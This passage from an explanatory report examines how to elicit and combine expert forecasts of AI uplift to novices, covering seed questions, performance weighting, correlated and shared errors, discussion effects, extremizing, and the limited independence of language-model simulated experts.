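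Cooke and colleagues also tested single best estimates, which don't enter into either score. The usual method, averaging the experts' middle values, had errors 1.65 times as large as those of performance weights. Its errors were also 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median. In the question about ground beef, the average of the middle values was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200. The ratio of 1.65 to 1.46 implies that performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Since equal weights need no seed questions, an organiser who can't find any can still get most of the improvement by combining whole distributions.

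Another objection is that experts' scores may differ only by luck. If so, the best expert on the seed questions would be no better than the others on anything else. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was there in 20. So some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within one set of questions.

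Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to report what they believe, and with few questions it may not. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the middle values, gets a calibration score of 0.55. The expert could raise that to 0.68 by setting one range too high, because ranges that never miss look too wide. Colson and Cooke reply that honesty is the best strategy over many questions. Ten questions are not many, but an expert would need to be very sure of the answers to benefit from this trick.

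### Finding seed questions about uplift

Hanea and colleagues say that the ideal source of seed questions is an experiment whose results will arrive shortly after the experts answer. Seed questions should also have the same format as the questions the organisers care about and require the same kind of thinking, because skill at one type of estimate may not carry over to another. A question about a model's benchmark score would therefore be a poor seed question for estimating uplift, since it tests whether an expert follows AI closely but not whether they can judge what a beginner would do with the model.

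Three kinds of result would come closer:

- The success rates of both groups in a trial that has finished but that nobody has published.
- The success rate of a control group alone, or of beginners on an ordinary training course without AI.
- The share of participants who complete each step of a longer task, such as the 22 steps in Active Site's trial.

Active Site's trial was an ideal source of seed questions until its results came out. Anyone qualified to join a panel on biological uplift has now probably heard that about 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, so organisers can no longer use that question. Each trial can supply seed questions only once, and trials are slow and expensive. To use another trial, organisers would have to reach an agreement with the researchers before publication, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with Active Site.

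Seed questions also take experts' time. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, so ten seed questions would take half a day before anyone had estimated uplift. SaferAI's ransomware study already required each expert to make 50 best guesses per round. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed elicitation methods for the OECD, add that testing experts may alienate them.

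Trial results are also flawed as seed questions because they depend partly on chance. Suppose an expert knew that exactly 8% of novices would succeed with AI. In a group of 77, anywhere from three to ten could easily succeed, so the expert's 90% range for the trial result should run from about 4% to 13%. Organisers need to make clear that they are asking about the trial's result, not about novices in general. Otherwise, the experts who know the most may score poorly because their ranges are too narrow.

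### Ten questions may be worth only five

One trial can supply the answers to many seed questions. Active Site measured five tasks in two groups, which gives ten success rates, about the number of seed questions in a typical study. Zhang and colleagues measured novices with and without AI on eight benchmarks, which gives 16 results.

But the chi-square test assumes that the questions are independent, and these are not. The same people did all of Active Site's tasks in the same laboratory, and one group did them with the same models. An expert who didn't foresee that novices would choose the wrong materials for assembling DNA would guess too high for both groups on that task, and probably for both groups on the combined result. The formula would count this one mistake several times.

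Calleo shows that related seed questions make experts look worse calibrated than they are. In one set of simulations with 100 strongly related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Calleo's simplest correction replaces $N$ in the formula with the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would provide as much information. In three real studies, which asked about similar quantities in different regions and periods, 21, 18 and 20 questions provided as much information as about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. These figures depend on how one models the relationships between questions, and other reasonable choices gave 8 to 15 for the study with 21 questions.

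If Ann and Bob's ten questions counted as only five, Ann's calibration score would rise to 0.86 and Bob's to 0.10. Bob's share of the weight would then rise from 3% to 25%, even though neither of them had changed an answer.

Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them counts for at most about 15 independent questions. At 0.5, the limit is about seven. For uplift, a few questions from each of several trials would therefore be better than all the questions from one trial.

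Drawing the test questions from several trials would also help separate skill from a tendency to guess high or low. If all the questions came from Active Site's trial, experts who tend to guess low would score well, though they might do badly on questions from Zhang and colleagues' study.

The correction may matter less for the combined estimate than for judging each expert. In Calleo's simulations, panels with corrected weights predicted new quantities about as well as panels with the usual weights, or slightly worse. The usual scores penalized every expert too heavily, but they penalized the badly calibrated experts most.

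### Seed questions go out of date

The classical model assumes that an expert who did well on the seed questions will do well on the others. In most fields where analysts have used it, such as food safety or the behaviour of ice sheets, the subject changes slowly enough for this assumption to be plausible. However, AI models can change between when experts answer the seed questions and when the decision is made.

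METR's trials with software developers show that the correct answer to a test question about AI can change quickly. The developers' forecast of a 24% time saving was badly wrong in the first trial but plausible in the second. Weights based on the first trial would have favoured the experts who expected least from AI, just as AI was becoming more useful.

Success rates without AI should go out of date more slowly, because beginners change little from year to year. These rates are also easier to obtain, but questions about them test only half of what an uplift estimate requires. The superforecasters in Active Site's survey would have looked like excellent judges of uplift if they had been tested only on seed questions about control groups, but they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

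Organisers could get round this by weighting experts' estimates of the baseline separately from their estimates of AI's effect. They could base the first weighting on questions about control groups and the second on questions about recent trials. The questions about recent trials would need replacing with almost every generation of models, so for now it may be impossible to find enough of them.

### The 15 best laboratory forecasters

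The Forecasting Research Institute's survey about Active Site's trial is the closest thing to a scored panel on uplift. Parry and colleagues ranked the 77 respondents by their "s-scores" on 12 questions whose answers had since become known. Like Cooke's two scores combined, s-scores are higher for forecasts that are both accurate and informative. Ten of the top 15 respondents were superforecasters, and the other five were biosecurity experts.

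Parry and colleagues used the scores to check whether the people who had forecast the trial best also had different views on epidemic risk. Unlike Cooke, they didn't use the scores to weight anyone's estimates. Treating these 15 as a panel for the next question about uplift would be premature, because nobody has tested whether they are better than the others at new questions.

Parry and colleagues selected the group after seeing the answers, so some of its success must be luck. Even if all 77 people were equally skilled, the 15 top scorers would score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average on the questions used to select them, and no better than average on new questions.

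The institute could use its existing data to test for lasting skill by ranking people on six of the questions and scoring them on the other six. This would be a weak test if the questions all concern the same trial. Calleo warns that when related questions are split at random, people who do well on both halves may simply have been right about that one set of results.

A repeat of the trial with newer models would in principle be a fairer test, and 65 of the forecasters have already predicted its result. But their forecasts for novices with AI are now too similar to show which forecasters are more accurate, so the test would need a question on which they still disagree.

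Evidence from other subjects gives little reason to expect superforecasters to always outperform subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate.

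The choice of scoring rule could also change who is in the top group. Cooke objects to rules that score each forecast separately and add up the results. In an example from *Response to discussants*, two forecasters each predict the chance of rain on 1,000 days, with forecasts ranging from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as predicted at every level. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A common rule of this kind gives the second forecaster the better score, 0.835 against 0.665, even though the second's percentages are badly wrong. Cooke's calibration score would favour the first, although someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second. Cooke's score is better suited to uplift, where the size of the estimate matters as well as its direction.

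### What weights would do to a divided panel

SaferAI's ransomware study in effect gave its nine experts equal weight. Weighting them by performance could have changed the results a great deal, because performance weights tend to concentrate on very few people. In one study that Calleo reanalysed, on political violence, a single expert received 98% of the weight. All 15 experts on that panel had calibration scores below 0.001, so that expert was the best of a poorly calibrated group.

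In the small panel of SaferAI's pilot, giving one expert almost all the weight would change the final answer for the hardest puzzle from the mean of 58% to either 38% or at least 70%. That might be an improvement, but only if the seed questions tested what the two groups disagreed about, which was how much unskilled people can do with an AI model. Questions about computer security in general could easily give the weight to an expert who was wrong about this.

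Seed questions can be useful even when there are too few for reliable weights. Hanea and colleagues point out that organisers can use seed questions to compare different methods of combining the same answers, including equal weights. Four or five questions based on recent trial results might also be enough to show that a whole panel guesses too high, an error that no choice of weights would correct if every expert made it.

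## When experts make the same mistake

Neither adding experts to a panel nor weighting them by performance can fix a mistake they all make. Even if their mistakes are only partly shared, the panel is only as informative as a much smaller panel of independent experts.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Suppose $n$ experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error averages zero and has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the panel's average combines $n$ individual variances with a covariance of $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of experts:

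$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent experts would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on the set's precision tend to be "remarkably low".

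If the errors of Active Site's 77 forecasters had a correlation of 0.3, the panel would be equivalent to 77/(1 + 76 × 0.3), or about 3.2 independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, the seven experts who finished SaferAI's pilot would be equivalent to 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75 independent experts. As a panel grows, its effective number of independent experts approaches but never exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between errors.

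| Correlation between errors | 7 experts | 20 experts | 77 experts | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.0 | Under 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Under 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Under 2 |

Nobody has measured the correlation for either panel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the errors of human forecasters in a crowd. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists much higher correlations between experts, of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual pages, the average correlation between their answers was 0.60. But the formula requires the correlation between errors, not answers, because good forecasters give similar answers partly because they are right.

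### A shared bias survives any average

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero, so a large enough panel of independent experts would get the right answer. Suppose instead that every expert's error is $b + u_i$, where $b$ is a bias they all share and $u_i$ is the expert's own error. The average error is then $b$ plus the average of the $u_i$, and only the second part shrinks as the panel grows.

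Changing the rule for combining answers doesn't help. If everyone's answer rises by 20 points, so does the mean, the median, and the mean of the answers left after dropping the highest and lowest. In general, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out that a shared error passes unchanged through every rule $g$ for which

$$g(x_1+b,\dots,x_n+b) = g(x_1,\dots,x_n)+b.$$

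Suppose the true success rate is 10% and five experts would have answered 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%, but all of them add 20 points because they overrate the AI model. Their answers become 24%, 27%, 30%, 33% and 36%, and both the mean and the median are 30%. Weighting the experts by performance also leaves the 20-point error in place, because the weights add up to 100%. Similarly, if an error multiplies every expert's odds by the same amount, it multiplies the geometric mean of those odds by that amount too.

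Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the effect on 15 language models, which researchers can ask the same question hundreds of times. The 529 questions asked for quantities with known values, such as physical sizes and counts. Each model's answers to a question were independent of each other, but they were wrong in the same way each time, so averaging 30 of them typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

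On a single question, the shared error is a bias of fixed but unknown size. Over many questions it varies, which makes the answers' errors correlated. If the shared error has variance $A$ and the individual errors have variance $B$, the correlation between two answers' errors is $A/(A+B)$. For a typical model the correlation was about 0.91, so 30 answers gave as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

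Seed questions, whose answers are already known, can remove part of a shared bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič used such questions to fit a correction that eliminated the models' overall tendency to guess too high or too low, but left the errors specific to each question. If human panels are similar, organisers could learn from trial results that experts generally expect too much of novices, but not that experts have misjudged one particular task.

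### Where shared errors come from

Broomell and Budescu note that experts on the same subject tend to have seen the same data, trained in similar ways, read the same reports and discussed them with each other. All of this applies to experts who estimate uplift.

Most experts judge a new AI model from the same few published benchmark scores. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, each expert's estimate is a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus random error. If one expert relies only on a virology test and another only on a chemistry test, and scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the experts' estimates will also have a correlation of 0.8 before random error is added. Giving everyone more benchmark results makes their estimates more alike. If all the tests overstate what a beginner can do with the AI model, the experts' estimates will too.

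When organisers give experts a baseline, such as the pilot's 25%, any error in it affects every answer. Murray and colleagues took the baselines for SaferAI's nine attack models from threat reports and past cases, and one expert reviewed each model. Each baseline is therefore close to a single opinion, no matter how many people then estimate the effect of AI.

Professional training biases experts' estimates in the same direction through the curse of expertise. Ten virologists who find a procedure easy will probably all underestimate how often beginners fail at it.

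Experts may make the same mistake because they asked the same chatbots for help with their estimates. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The public's forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. This is weak evidence that chatbots don't influence experts' estimates. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

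Discussion can also spread an error, but it can correct one too, so its effect is harder to judge.

### When discussion helps

SaferAI's pilot shows how discussion can make people agree more without making their estimates more accurate. For the 244-minute puzzle, the answers in group A ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. In group B, the answers went from 32% and 35% to 33% and 33%. But the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Both groups were estimating the same number, so after discussion at least one average was wrong by more than 12 points.

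An identity from statistics explains why agreement is such a poor guide. If $t$ is the truth and $\bar{x}$ is the average of the answers $x_i$, then

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The panel's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus a measure of how much they disagree. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* to explain why AI forecasters with different views combine well.

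Suppose the truth is 5% and three experts answer 5%, 20% and 50%, an average of 25%. If discussion moves each of them halfway to the average, they answer 15%, 22.5% and 37.5%. The root-mean-square error of their individual answers falls from 27 points to 22, but their average is still 25%, so the panel's estimate is no more accurate than before. A study that measures only individual accuracy would overstate the benefit of this discussion.

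The average improves only if the people whose estimates are furthest off change them the most. If the expert who said 50% had misread the question and changes the answer to 20%, the average falls to 15%. But if that expert persuades the one with the right answer to switch to 35%, the average rises to 35%. Discussion is therefore most useful for clearing up misreadings, as with the starfish estimates, and for sharing facts that only one person knows, but it is dangerous when the most persuasive person is wrong.

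Experiments on people have also had mixed results. Some evidence favours IDEA's discussion stage, but Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, which found that social influence made estimates converge without making them more accurate. They also cite a 2017 study by Joshua Becker and colleagues, which found that the effect of social influence depends on who influences whom.

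In their own experiment with language models, three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but barely changed the error the team members shared. Accuracy improved slightly, but it improved at least as much when each model revised its answer without seeing the others'. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion among human experts could likewise come from thinking about the question twice. Organisers could test this by asking half the panel to revise their answers alone.

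### Extremizing

Experts may also share too little information rather than too much. Suppose two experts think an event has a 50% chance, and each then learns a different fact that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each should now say 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the experts' estimates, 80%, is too cautious because each expert knows only one of the facts.

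Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. A common method raises the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1. With $a = 2$, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 16 to 1 (94%), which is correct in this example. But extremizing also gives 94% when both experts have the same fact, even if that fact is worthless.

| Evidence behind the two answers of 80% | Right answer | Average | Extremized |
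|---|---|---|---|
| Two different sound facts | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| The same sound fact | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| The same fact, which turns out to mean nothing | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The last row could describe a forecast of uplift. The event might be that at least 20% of novices with AI complete a laboratory task, and the shared fact might be that the model outscored virologists on a written test. If the test score has no bearing on the result, the true chance remains 50%. A forecast of 80% then has an expected squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the extremized forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

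The same is true of larger panels. Let $S$ be the strength of the evidence that all the experts share, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), and let $P$ be the average strength of their private evidence. If $n$ experts start from 50%, averaging their log-odds gives $S+P$. Someone with all the evidence would arrive at $S+nP$, because the shared part counts only once. Extremizing with a power of $n$ gives $nS+nP$. If the shared evidence is mistaken, extremizing also multiplies that mistake by $n$.

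Broomell and Budescu describe research on two extreme cases. In one, experts' judgements are independent apart from their connection to the truth, and the average becomes steadily better at telling true statements from false ones as the panel grows. In the other, the experts all have the same underlying probability in mind and differ only by random noise, and the average doesn't steadily improve in this way. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how to combine opinions that depend on each other because the experts share information. Organisers should ask each expert which evidence they used, because they would need to know this to combine uplift estimates in the same way.

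Extremizing is especially risky for rare events, because the starting point is far from 50%. Suppose two experts begin with a 0.1% risk of an epidemic, and different sound evidence leads each of them to 0.3%. Combining their evidence raises the estimate to about 0.9%, but squaring the odds of 0.3% lowers it to 0.0009%. The method also makes no sense for estimates of the percentage of novices who will succeed, since that is a quantity, not the chance of an event. Squaring the odds would have cut the laboratory panel's forecast for novices with AI from 27% to 12%, which is closer to the result only because the true rate happened to be low.

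### Whether simulated experts add independent views

Language models can simulate any number of experts, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of better models may not be more diverse.

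The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

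Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise, and by Clemen and Winkler's formula they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That conclusion may be too strong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more than expected just because some questions are hard for everyone. In Spiro's study, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so an unpredictable outcome affects every forecaster's error in the same way. If two forecasters know nothing and pick unrelated numbers around 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. This effect must explain some of the 0.77, and it is unclear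 whether the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from comparable questions. The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Newer models still differ enough for the choice between them to matter. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts from five AI systems on 113 questions. The best combination used four of the systems. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that either could replace the other. These differences have no confidence intervals and could partly be luck.

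There may be few models as distinctive as Grok 4 to choose from. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds only modest diversity among models from 20 providers.

SaferAI's simulated experts were all Claude Sonnet 4.5 in different roles, which is the arrangement least likely to produce independent opinions. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. At those correlations, five answers from one model would be worth 1.1 independent opinions, and one answer from each of five models would be worth 1.5. These figures are only a rough guide, because their models were much smaller than Claude and answered a different kind of question. Giving each copy its own instructions improved the teams a little, but not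 by a statistically significant amount after a correction for the number of tests.

Simulated experts may also make the same errors as human experts, because they were trained on human writing. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human experts as one sign that simulated estimates are reliable, but two panels that rely on the same misleading benchmark will also agree. Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated estimates against known values, which is better evidence, although those values were benchmark results rather than beginners' success rates. For now, it seems best to treat a simulated panel of any size as one additional opinion.

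### What organisers can do

**It helps to draw a panel from more than one profession.** Suppose the errors of people in the same profession have a correlation of 0.5, and those of people in different professions 0.1. Ten virologists are then worth 1.8 independent experts, and adding more virologists can never raise that above two. Five virologists and five laboratory teachers are worth 2.9. Broomell and Budescu cite 1978 work by Hogarth showing that an extra expert who lowers the average correlation can be worth more than one who is more accurate alone.

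But mixing professions doesn't remove an error they all share. Active Site's forecasters came from three different groups, and each group's median forecast for novices with AI was too high. A better mixture would include people who use different evidence, such as those who have watched beginners work with AI.

Organisers should privately collect everyone's first answers to all the questions before any discussion. SaferAI did this in its ransomware study but not in its pilot.

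Private answers aren't fully independent, because the experts have read the same material. Giving experts different evidence at first and letting them exchange it later would help. Several small groups that never meet are also better than one large group, because disagreement between them reveals uncertainty that discussion within a single group might have hidden. SaferAI split people from the same organisation between its two groups and included both the public and private sectors in each, but the groups still reached different conclusions.

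**Organisers can ask forecasters about the baseline and the uplift separately.** If forecasters share an error about the baseline, organisers can then replace their estimates with a measurement. For Active Site's trial, the virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply novices' success rate by 1.33, and the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. Multiplying the measured baseline of 6.6% by these factors gives 8.8% for the virologists, who originally forecast 40%, and 13.2% for the superforecasters, who originally forecast 16%. Both adjusted forecasts are closer to the actual result of 5.2%, and much closer to each other. This example is favourable because the baseline comes from the same trial. Ratios of medians can also mislead.

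The experts should estimate the baseline before they see anyone else's figure. It may even be worth using different people for the two questions, so that one person's view of beginners doesn't affect both answers. The estimates would be less consistent, though. Murray and colleagues kept the same experts throughout each model because estimating one quantity helped the experts estimate the next.

**Report the spread, but don't treat it as the full uncertainty.** Experts who share a mistake can agree closely, so disagreement reveals only their individual errors. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers, the standard error of their average is

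$$s\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}+\frac{1}{n}}.$$

If 77 answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 2.3 points if the errors are independent and 13.3 if their correlation $r$ is 0.3. The answers alone don't show which figure is right. Organisers could publish the standard error for several values of $r$ and label each answer by group.

The only way to measure how much error experts share is to compare many of their forecasts with results. Organisers should therefore ask for forecasts before every uplift trial, even when no decision depends on them, and record the experts' reasons. After ten or twenty trials, they could begin to estimate the experts' average bias and the correlation between their errors. If most of a panel cites the same benchmark and the forecasts turn out badly wrong, organisers will at least have some idea what to ask about next time.
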